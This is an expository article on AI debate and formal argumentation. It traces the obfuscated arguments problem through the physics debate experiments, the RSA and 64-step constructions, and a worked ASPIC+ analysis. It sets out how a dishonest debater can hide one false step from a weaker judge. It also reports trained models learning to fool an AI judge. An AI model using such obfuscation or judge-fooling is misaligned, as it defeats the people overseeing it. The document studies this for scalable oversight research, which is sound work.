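# Whether formal argumentation semantics help with the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate

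## What is AI debate, and what does a formal argumentation semantics compute?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which wins. Researchers in formal argumentation, an older field between logic and computer science, represent a dispute as a graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows between them. A semantics is a rule that computes from the graph which arguments a reasonable person could accept. An AI debate is also a dispute, so it can be drawn as a graph and evaluated with a semantics. It is less clear whether the result would help the judge, because in the hardest debates the decisive mistake is somewhere in a long argument and neither debater can find it.

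### Debate before a weaker judge

Training an AI system on human feedback requires a human who can tell a good output from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far people can do this. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image. They can't perform others but can still judge the result, such as whether an oddly built robot has landed a backflip. In a third kind of task, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the human to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its claim may itself be mistaken in a way the human can't see, and so may any reply to it. The paper proposes letting this exchange continue until it reaches something the human can judge.

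In the game Irving and colleagues defined, both agents see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. The debates are used for training, and once training is over, developers can use the opening answers without running the rest of the debate. The scheme depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

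Their first example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Many other relevant considerations, such as the beaches, the month and Hawaii, never come up. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point, every reply to it and every reply to that, which is far too big to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree. Irving and colleagues argue that if both players are strong, one path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best.

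Their example of counting primes is cleaner, because the debate ends at a claim the judge can check with certainty. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below a million. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong. Bob picks a half-count he says is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some arithmetic and test that number for primality. For numbers of up to $n$ binary digits, the debate takes about $n$ rounds, while counting directly means testing $2^n$ numbers.

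In recursive debate, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the first debater breaks that one up in turn, with the process repeating from there. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the debaters as following a single branch of sub-problems, with human judges ruling only on the last one.

In every round of the prime game, Bob must know which half contains the error. In the 2018 theory he always knows, because Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power and restricted only the judge. Under that assumption, they showed that debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opponent, the same judge checking one system's answers can settle only questions in NP, the class of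 problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023) objected that the honest side in the original scheme might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many.

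Another problem arises when debaters are limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest Alice can break an easy question into subclaims that are hard to assess, and Bob may then fail to find the flaw even if he knows there is one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

So far, experiments on debate have settled little about the obfuscated arguments problem. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two agents debated which handwritten digit a picture showed, and could reveal only a few of its pixels to the judge, a weak image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, which made the test favorable to debate. Later studies used human and AI judges, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports their common finding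 that judges do better with two debaters than with a single AI adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the gains had appeared where the debaters held information that the judge lacked, and had not carried over to set-ups with little or no such advantage. Obfuscation arises when reasoning is too long to check, so gains from sharing hidden information are weak evidence about it.

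### Arguments and attacks

A formal argumentation semantics evaluates all the arguments in a finished dispute together, whereas a debate shows the judge one path through them. The standard definitions come from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), in which Dung wanted to give a precise account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

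Dung defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which of them attack which. The framework leaves out the wording of the arguments and the reasons why one counts against another. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. Dung calls such an argument "acceptable with respect to" the set. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

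Grounded semantics, the most cautious of the standard rules, applies these definitions repeatedly. It starts with the empty set and keeps replacing the current set with all the arguments that set defends, until nothing changes. If $F(S)$ is the set of all arguments that $S$ defends, the computation runs through $\emptyset$, $F(\emptyset)$, $F(F(\emptyset))$ and so on, up to a set $E$ with $F(E) = E$, called the grounded extension. The first round collects the arguments with no attackers, because they need no defence and so count as defended even by the empty set.

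Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, gives an example with three arguments about a man named Ralph.

- A: Ralph goes fishing, because it is Sunday.
- B: Ralph doesn't go fishing, because it is Mother's Day and he visits his parents.
- C: Ralph can't visit his parents, because it is a leap year and they are away on vacation.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. In the first round only C qualifies, since A and B both have attackers and the empty set attacks nothing: $F(\emptyset) = \{C\}$. The second round adds A, because A's only attacker is B and C attacks B: $F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}$. B stays out because C attacks it and nothing attacks C. The third round returns $\{A, C\}$ again, so the computation stops, and the accepted arguments support the conclusion that Ralph goes fishing. Caminada says that C "reinstates" A.

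If someone adds a fourth argument D, that the parents have cancelled their vacation, and D attacks C, the first round gives $\{D\}$ and the second gives $\{B, D\}$. The third round adds nothing, so A is rejected. A was accepted when it stood alone, rejected after B was added, accepted again after C and rejected again after D. Each verdict was correct for the graph at that stage, but the computation takes into account only the arguments already in the graph.

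Caminada also describes the result with labels, which are often easier to read. An argument is *in* exactly when all its attackers are out, and *out* exactly when at least one attacker is in. Any other argument is *undecided*. In the chain, C must be in because it has no attackers, so B must be out and A must be in.

Grounded and preferred semantics can give different results when two arguments attack each other. In the standard example, one argument is that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other is that, as a Republican, he is not a pacifist. Both arguments are attacked, so the first round of the grounded computation collects nothing, the grounded extension is empty, and both arguments are undecided. Preferred semantics returns every admissible set that isn't contained in a larger admissible set. Each Nixon argument defends itself by attacking the other, so there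 are two preferred extensions, one containing only the Quaker argument and one containing only the Republican argument. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every preferred extension and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one, so both Nixon arguments are credulously but not sceptically accepted. On the Ralph chain, the two semantics agree, and the only preferred extension is $\{A, C\}$.

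One unanswered argument can break such a tie. Dung opens his paper with a quarrel between a man and a woman whose countries are at war. He says that talks are impossible because her government doesn't recognise his. She replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, so if the quarrel stopped there, it would be a tie, as in the Nixon example. He then adds that hers is a terrorist government, which excuses his government's refusal to recognise it and so attacks her reply. Nothing attacks this last argument, so the grounded computation accepts it in round one. It accepts his opening argument in round two and stops, with her reply rejected.

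Real disputes often leave more undecided than this. A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, analyses a dispute about vaccination. One argument favours vaccination programmes because they save lives, and another opposes them because independent sources report serious side effects. Major medical organisations call those sources unreliable, and the sources say the same of the organisations. The arguments for and against vaccination attack each other, as do the two claims of unreliability, and the organisations' claim also attacks the argument against vaccination. Every argument has an attacker, so grounded semantics accepts none of them. Preferred semantics returns three extensions. The argument for vaccination is in two of them, but no argument is in all three.

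Preferred semantics can also accept no arguments. In another of Caminada's examples, Bert calls Ernie unreliable, Ernie calls Elmo unreliable and Elmo calls Bert unreliable. None of the three arguments can defend itself and any two of them conflict, so the only preferred extension is the empty set. All three are undecided under either rule.

### Premises, rules and scores

A Dung argument has no internal structure, which is awkward for a debate over a long chain of reasoning, where the dispute is usually about one step. ASPIC+, a framework for structured argumentation, adds that structure. The tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* represents each argument as a tree, with premises at the bottom and inference rules leading up to a conclusion at the top. Ordinary premises are open to attack, but axioms are not. Strict rules guarantee the conclusion if the premises are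 true, while defeasible rules create only a presumption.

In the tutorial's example, someone jogging in Holland Park one morning saw John there. Holland Park is in London, so John was in London. The step from the park to London is strict, but the step from seeing John to his being there is defeasible, because the jogger could be mistaken. Jan then says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which attacks the conclusion that John was in the park. If the jogger had only assumed that John was in the park, Jan's report would have attacked a premise instead. Later we learn that there was a robbery in the park that morning, that John is a suspect, and that Jan is his friend. This attacks the inference from Jan's statement to its truth. Jan did make the statement, but it is no longer good evidence because he has a reason to lie.

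An objection can thus attack an ordinary premise, a defeasible step, or the conclusion of a defeasible step, and it counts against every larger argument that contains the part it attacks. It can't attack a strict step, so someone who is sure that the step's conclusion is false has to look for the fault in the premises or the arguments behind them. ASPIC+ also allows preferences between arguments, so that an attack fails if its target is strictly preferred to the attacker. The output is an ordinary Dung graph, and the grounded or preferred computation runs on it as before.

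Another extension adds support links and numerical strengths. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a system in which several language models jointly check a claim, uses the usual definition of a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework: a finite set of arguments, a set of attack links, a separate set of support links, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's initial strength, which a gradual semantics then raises or lowers according to the strengths of the argument's supporters and attackers.

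*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case. The Greens claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions (base score 0.7). Conservatives attack this claim by saying the tax raises costs for households and firms (0.6). The Greens support it by adding that the revenue can pay for renewable energy (0.8). The support outweighs the attack by 0.2, so the main claim's score rises slightly, to about 0.712. That figure depends on the choice of rule. DF-QuAD, the gradual semantics that Ng and colleagues use, gives 0.76 on the same graph with the same scores. Grounded semantics has no notion of support, so it would count only the unanswered attack and reject the claim.

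### From an exchange to a graph

The holiday debate can be drawn as a graph whose four nodes are Alaska, Bali, the late passport and the expedited service. Alaska and Bali attack each other because the judge is taking only one trip. The late passport attacks Bali, and the expedited service attacks the late passport. After Alice raises the passport problem, and before Bob answers it, nothing attacks the passport node, so it is in, Bali is out and Alaska is in, which puts Alice ahead. Once Bob brings up the expedited service, the passport node is out, and Alaska and Bali are left attacking each other. Grounded semantics then leaves both undecided, while preferred semantics returns two extensions, one with Alaska and one with Bali.

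In the story, though, Bob is ahead at that point because the judge thinks Bali sounds warmer. The graph doesn't include that judgement. For the semantics to make Bob the winner, someone has to add it, for instance as an ASPIC+ preference that cancels Alaska's attack on Bali. Then Bali is in and Alaska is out. The semantics computed the consequences correctly with and without the preference, but the result depended on the judge's input.

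Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, separate the stages of such systems. The first stage produces the arguments and the links between them, and the next assigns strengths, weights or preferences. The semantics then runs on the result, and a last step turns its output into a decision. Only the semantics is formal argumentation in the strict sense. Given the graph, it computes a status or a strength for each node. The nodes, links and base scores come from elsewhere, nowadays usually from a language model.

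In MArgE, three small language models write arguments for and against a claim and label each one as supporting or attacking. A fourth model scores the arguments. The semantics then computes the strength of the claim, and the system answers "true" if the strength is at least 0.5. Ng and colleagues count it as an advantage that the scoring step marks down obvious fabrications, and in their worked example two such arguments get a score of 0.05. This advantage comes from the scoring model, not the semantics. If the model had given the same two arguments 0.9, the semantics would have carried the error into the strength of the claim.

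Links can be wrong too. The Conservatives' point about costs is a reason not to adopt a carbon tax, but it doesn't seem to bear on the claim it is supposed to attack, that the tax reduces emissions. Removing that link raises the main claim's strength from 0.712 to about 0.82 under Alfano and colleagues' rule. The computation can't detect this problem because the rule doesn't take the arguments' content into account.

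When a debate is evaluated as a tree of arguments and replies, an argument that nobody makes can't affect the verdict. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes dialogues in which each move is winning or losing. The last replies in the tree start as winning, and a move loses if any reply that attacks it is winning. Working up from the last replies gives a verdict on the opening claim. This verdict provably matches the one from the semantics if the parties "play logically perfectly", meaning that they make every argument that the rules allow and that someone could construct from what the parties have already said. If Bob is unable to construct one of those arguments, he doesn't meet this condition, and the tree has no node for the argument he didn't make.

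Suppose Alice defends a false answer in a debate with a hundred plausible steps. Each step becomes a node in a graph, with links to other nodes and, if the framework uses them, a fairly high base score. One step is false, but neither Alice, Bob nor the judge can tell which. Does computing the graph's grounded extension, its preferred extensions or the strengths of its nodes help the judge reject the answer?

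## How can a debater hide one false step so that nobody can find it?

A team at OpenAI came across arguments like Alice's in 2019, while testing debate with people in every role. Debaters who understood a physics question stood in for capable AI systems, and people who didn't understand it judged them. The team reasoned that if some set of rules let laypeople get honest answers from experts, similar rules might work for training AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

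### Physics debates with lay judges

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how these debates worked. One debater defended the correct answer and argued honestly throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick the right answer, and the team wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (The level stays the same, because the cube already displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

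The early debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the exchange away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore added structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, object to the other's claims, and say which objections they dispute. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on its last round, when the dispute should be narrow.

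Dishonest debaters then used vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. To stop this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge any contradiction. The copy doesn't know what has happened since. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the debate up to that point could play the copy.

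The rules still treated Alice's argument as correct if Bob couldn't point to a flaw in it, so Alice could win with a very large argument that was slightly wrong somewhere. Cross-examination catches a debater who changes her story, but it doesn't help Bob here. Alice can state every step precisely and stick to it, because she doesn't know which step is false either.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build such arguments and that they had no fix for them. Crowd workers had judged poorly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. To find careful readers who didn't know the physics, the researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

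Barnes and Christiano drew the arguments as trees. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the node itself. They published trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and knew of no easier way to find the flaw in any of them than checking every node. At the early branches, they didn't know which half contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

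The recipe starts from the answer Alice has to defend, which may be false. She picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that it is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both claims the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has so many false assumptions to draw on that a false claim is easy to defend.

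### Why honest arguments look the same

Judges could distrust long, intricate arguments if honest debaters never needed them. To test whether they do, Barnes and Christiano started two argument trees for correct answers. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. The other, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes but only one finished branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of that tree's nodes as it stood.

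The debaters also hardly disagreed about the final claims. At most, one side gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. Someone who believed that exactly one of 25 equally plausible steps was false would also give each step 96%.

With a gap this small, the judge must be very confident in a claim to favour the honest debater. The rules scored debaters on the probabilities they stated, using a logarithmic measure of the evidence for one debater over the other. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. The honest debater gains $\ln(0.999/0.96) \approx 0.04$ if the claim is true and loses $\ln(0.04/0.001) \approx 3.7$ if it is false. The judge will therefore favour the honest debater only if they are at least about 98.9% sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour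 the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

An obfuscated argument has a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong. A small number of flawed steps make it invalid, but the argument is so large that any simple search is unlikely to find one of them. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

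The honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones have a correct conclusion, and both debaters know it. They are also very large, and a few errors would invalidate them. The dishonest debater claims that such errors exist but says he can't locate them. For the two cases to look alike, the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw. Otherwise, the opponent's failure to find one would be evidence that the argument is sound.

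In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument. One debater thinks a flaw is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other disagrees. Any step the judge checks is always correct if the argument is honest and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that might reveal an obfuscated argument. Such an argument usually doesn't follow how the debater reached the belief, but often an honest argument doesn't either. An expert may reach an answer through intuitions and simplifications, and then have to justify each of them to a layperson or write an argument that doesn't use them. Length isn't a reliable sign either, because the honest trees were also long and had many nodes where an error could have undermined them.

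This evidence shows that such arguments exist and that the people who built them couldn't see how a judge would spot them. Barnes and Christiano published a few example trees but no win rates, so the evidence doesn't show how often such arguments would win. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. She added that people may not be naturally good at this strategy, while AI systems might be. The researchers thought the strategy's benefit to a dishonest debater was less clear in free-text debates, where ambiguity and evasion were available anyway.

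### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano also give a cleaner example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that a security company published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, but no known method can find the factors in a feasible time on ordinary computers.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob replies that RSA-2048 fails a primality test. He proves the test correct in two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never labels a prime composite. Alice picks a number $X$ and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and that it has none above $X$.

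This pair of claims needs a small correction. A product of two different primes has one prime factor below its square root and one above it, so Bob would know of a false claim to attack wherever $X$ lay. The example works if Alice considers only possible factors up to the square root, which is all she needs, and places $X$ so that the smaller prime is equally likely to be on either side.

Exactly one of her claims is then false, and Bob can't tell which. If he could choose the right half every time, he could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times. Unlike in the game of counting primes, Bob has limited computing power here, so knowing that Alice's answer is wrong doesn't help him find the error. Alice can also copy his objection by saying that either the lemma or the step from the lemma to the test must be wrong, and that she doesn't know which.

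*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up, describes a debate in which Alice splits the range up to the disputed number into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, but neither debater knows which, so Bob has to check every interval. Recursive debate was supposed to avoid this work by following a single branch.

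Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding an error in the proof about the primality test is much easier than factoring. Alice's failure to find an error would then be evidence that the proof is sound, while Bob's failure to find a factor would be no evidence that there isn't one. The rules could then ban arguments that depend on questions as hard as factoring. The 2024 follow-up suggests that Bob could instead multiply two primes of his own choosing and question a fresh copy of Alice about the product. But the physics trees had no such obvious difference in kind between the honest and dishonest arguments, and mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years.

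### One false step among 64

Barnes and Christiano's example in formal logic removes the difference in difficulty between the two sides. Let $G$ be the answer that Alice defends. She picks a proposition $P$ that neither debater can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false, such as whether some digit of $\pi$ far beyond anyone's reach is even. She then makes two claims:

- $P \Rightarrow G$
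- $(P \Rightarrow G) \Rightarrow G$

The arrow means "if … then" in the logical sense, so an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If both claims are true, $G$ follows, because the second claim is that $G$ holds whenever the first claim does. The inference is valid whatever $P$ is, so Bob can't attack it.

| $G$ | $P$ | $P \Rightarrow G$ | $(P \Rightarrow G) \Rightarrow G$ |
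|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | **false** | true |
| false | false | true | **false** |
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |

Suppose $G$ is false. If $P$ is true, $P \Rightarrow G$ is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion, and $(P \Rightarrow G) \Rightarrow G$ is true because its premise is false. If $P$ is false, $P \Rightarrow G$ is true, so $(P \Rightarrow G) \Rightarrow G$ has a true premise and a false conclusion and is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and which one depends on whether $P$ is true. If $G$ is true, both claims are true because their conclusion is true.

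Alice now treats each of the two claims as a new $G$ and splits it in the same way, with a fresh proposition each time. A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false claim. So if $G$ is false, every round has exactly one false claim, and if $G$ is true, no round has any. Six rounds give $2^6 = 64$ final claims, or leaves. If $G$ is false, a coin-flip proposition determines which of the two branches contains the error in each round, so each leaf has a $(1/2)^6 = 1/64$ chance of being the false one.

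Barnes and Christiano's version opens with the claims $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$ in support of an answer $F$, and uses the pair above from the second round on. As with the pair above, exactly one of the opening claims is false when $F$ is false. But $A$ can also be false when $F$ is true, so a correct answer could end up with a faulty argument. Using the pair above from the start avoids this and gives the honest and dishonest trees the same form.

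The example models only where the error is. Its leaves are longer and stranger than $G$, whereas subclaims in a real debate should become simpler as the debate goes on. A judge would also question the relevance of the digits of $\pi$ to an ice cube. Barnes and Christiano's general recipe deals with this by requiring subclaims that sound relevant. The 64-step argument also assumes that the judge can check any leaf correctly but can't judge the larger claims above the leaves, and that nobody can settle the propositions Alice picked. Anyone who could settle them would need only six answers to trace the error to its leaf.

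Suppose the judge starts out thinking $G$ is 50% likely to be true, checks one leaf at random and finds it true. The leaf was certain to be true if $G$ is true, and had a 63 in 64 chance of being true if $G$ is false, so the judge's probability for $G$ should rise to about 50.4%.

### What the honest side can do

Bob may have excellent reasons for believing that $G$ is false, perhaps because his own concepts give him the answer quickly. He can then correctly tell the judge that at least one of the 64 steps must be false, which is called a joint objection. But a dishonest Bob facing 64 true steps can make the same objection. If the judge accepts joint objections without further support, no long honest argument can win, and if the judge rejects them, Alice wins with a false answer.

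Bob can also pick a leaf and dispute it, but there is a 63 in 64 chance that the leaf is true and the judge will rule against him.

Barnes and Christiano's rules gave Bob another option, because debaters could state conditional probabilities. If Bob knows that two claims can't both be true but not which one is false, he can give the first 50% and the second 0% given that the first is true. With 64 leaves, he would give the first 63/64, the second 62/63 given that the first is true, and so on, down to 0% for the last leaf given that the other 63 are true. These numbers express his position exactly, but a judge looking at the last leaf by itself will probably find it true. Bob's only reason for giving it 0% is his belief that $G$ is false, which is what the debate is about. A dishonest Bob could state the same numbers against an honest argument.

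If Bob has a short argument against $G$, he can win by having the judge check every step. He has more difficulty when his argument also has to be long, which Barnes and Christiano thought would be common. Experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out, in reasonable time, an equally strong argument that a layperson can verify step by step. Some expert knowledge comes from seeing many cases, and an argument built from simple steps may not reflect it. For the same reason, Barnes doubted that a debate about whether Alice's argument looked suspicious would settle the matter. Bob might only be able to say that he has solved many physics problems and that this approach feels messy.

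Sixty-four steps are few enough to check one by one, but thirty rounds instead of six would give more than a billion leaves. Alice wouldn't have to write them all out, because a debate follows only one branch and she needs one new proposition per round.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would find a flaw if it had one. The argument must either be small enough for a search to find a single error, or be robust, so that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are false. The 64-step argument is not at all robust, because one false leaf is enough to make its conclusion wrong. How much checking such an argument needs depends on what the judge knows about its structure.

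This fell far short of the original hope. Cross-examination had extended the PSPACE result for unlimited debaters to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. With limited debaters, Barnes and Christiano expected to reach only MA, the class of problems for which a judge who may use random choices can verify a complete written proof of manageable length. A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported steps. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

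They believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough. For those decisions, researchers would have to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find ways to trust what a model has learned from its data without checking it through debate.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Five years later, the problem was still an obstacle to using debate as evidence that an AI system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch, by Buhl and colleagues, covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. One of its key assumptions is that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments. The case depends on debate giving the same answers as a process, too large to carry out, that would expand every branch and have a judge rule on each one. Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments the main way this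 could fail, since the full process would expose the false step and a debate along one branch might not. They were optimistic about a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, but still listed avoiding obfuscated arguments as an open problem.

They also listed as an open question whether obfuscated arguments actually arise as predicted. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is more confident, saying that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human experiments and that some debates are likely to end up there. The experiments only partly support this. Debaters trying to win did find the strategy, but they were people arguing about a small set of physics questions, and nobody had trained them over thousands of debates to see what strategy they would settle on.

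Google DeepMind includes debate in its plans for supervising systems that people can't check directly, but in 2025 it still regarded obfuscated arguments as an unsolved research problem. Its researchers helped design prover-estimator debate, and the July 2026 version of that work claims to mitigate the problem for arguments that don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims. It also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined that condition wrongly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of arguments. The 64-step argument is outside this class because a single false leaf reverses its conclusion.

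*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments in which Google DeepMind also trained language models through debate. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and another language model judges whether she is right. The judge's verdict is the training reward. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy rose and then fell. With Bob, it levelled off above that peak, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still count Bob's behaviour as a limitation. He pointed out real mistakes, but he also wrote in capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of his visible replies because, in preliminary experiments without the limit,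 he fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. The judge saw the whole solution and the whole debate, so these results are weak evidence about arguments too long for anyone to read in full.

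## What verdict does a semantics return when one step is false and unlocated?

Alice's 64-step argument is small enough to evaluate by hand. If her answer $G$ is false, exactly one of the argument's 64 claims is false, and neither debater can tell which. The verdicts below are derived from the definitions of ASPIC+ and are not published results about AI debate, but the main ones can be checked against published theorems about ASPIC+.

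### The argument as a graph

Each of the 64 claims becomes an ordinary premise, $p_1$ to $p_{64}$, which is open to attack. The inference from the claims to $G$ is valid, so it becomes a strict rule, $p_1, \ldots, p_{64} \rightarrow G$. R is the argument that applies this rule. Alice built R by splitting claims in six rounds, but every inference along the way is valid, so one rule can represent them all. ASPIC+ allows this because its rules can express either facts about a particular domain or general laws of reasoning, according to *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018). Initially, no argument is preferred to another.

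The graph also needs a way to reason backwards from a false conclusion. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, recommends adding every transposition of each strict rule. A transposition swaps one premise with the conclusion and negates both. For example, if being married implies not being a bachelor, then being a bachelor implies not being married. The rule behind R has 64 transpositions, one for each step. The transposition for step 17 is that if $G$ is false and the other 63 steps are true, then step 17 is false. ASPIC+ doesn't add these rules automatically, so whoever builds the graph has to include them.

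### The verdict in four cases

If Bob raises no objection, nothing attacks R or its premises. The first round of the grounded computation then accepts them all, and the only preferred extension also contains them all, so both semantics accept the false answer.

Suppose instead that Bob guesses, and enters the claim that step 17 is false as an ordinary premise without any supporting argument. His claim and step 17 attack each other, and his claim also attacks R, which depends on step 17. Grounded semantics leaves all three undecided, while preferred semantics returns two extensions, one with R and one with Bob's claim. The judge then checks step 17, and the finding becomes an axiom, which nothing can attack. If $G$ is false and Bob is guessing blindly, step 17 is true 63 times in 64. His claim is then out and R is in again. Finding one step true is very weak evidence for $G$, but it moves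 R from undecided to accepted.

In the dialogues that Modgil describes, Bob could attack step 17 without making a claim, just by asking why the step is true. The question would count as an attack until Alice gave an argument for the step, because the burden of proof is on whoever made the claim. But Bob could ask the same question about a true step.

Suppose Bob has a short argument H that $G$ is false, built from axioms and strict rules, so nothing can attack it. H doesn't attack R directly, because R reaches $G$ by a strict inference and ASPIC+ doesn't allow attacks on the conclusions of strict inferences. But H and any 63 of the premises imply, by transposition, that the remaining premise is false. This gives 64 counterarguments, $B_1$ to $B_{64}$. For example, $B_{17}$ uses H and every step except step 17 to conclude that step 17 is false. It attacks step 17, R, and the other 63 counterarguments,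 because R and those counterarguments all use step 17 as a premise. The graph has 130 arguments (the 64 premises, R, H and the 64 counterarguments) and 4,160 attacks.

Only H has no attackers in this graph, so the first round of the grounded computation accepts H. The second round adds nothing, because H attacks no other argument and so defends none. Grounded semantics therefore accepts that $G$ is false and leaves R, all 64 steps and all 64 counterarguments undecided.

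Preferred semantics returns 64 extensions. One contains H, $B_{17}$ and every step except step 17. This extension defends itself because only the other counterarguments attack its members, and $B_{17}$ attacks all of those counterarguments. The other 63 extensions have the same form, each with a different step missing. R needs all 64 steps, so no extension contains it, and every extension contains H. Bob wins under both semantics, even though nobody has found the false step.

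In the last case, H rests on one ordinary premise $h$, from which it follows strictly that $G$ is false. Transposition now also works against H, because if $G$ is true, $h$ is false. R can be extended by one step into an attack on $h$, and this extended argument also attacks H and all 64 counterarguments. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. Preferred semantics returns 65 extensions, of which 64 contain H and omit one step of R, while the other contains all of R and omits $h$.

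| What Bob enters | Grounded semantics | Preferred semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts R | One extension, with R |
| An objection to one step, which the judge finds true | Accepts R | One extension, with R |
| An objection to one step, which the judge finds false | Rejects R | One extension, without R |
| H, which nothing can attack | Accepts H, leaves R undecided | 64 extensions, all with H and none with R |
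| H, with one premise open to attack | Leaves both undecided | 65 extensions, 64 with H and one with R |

### How the results fit the theory of ASPIC+

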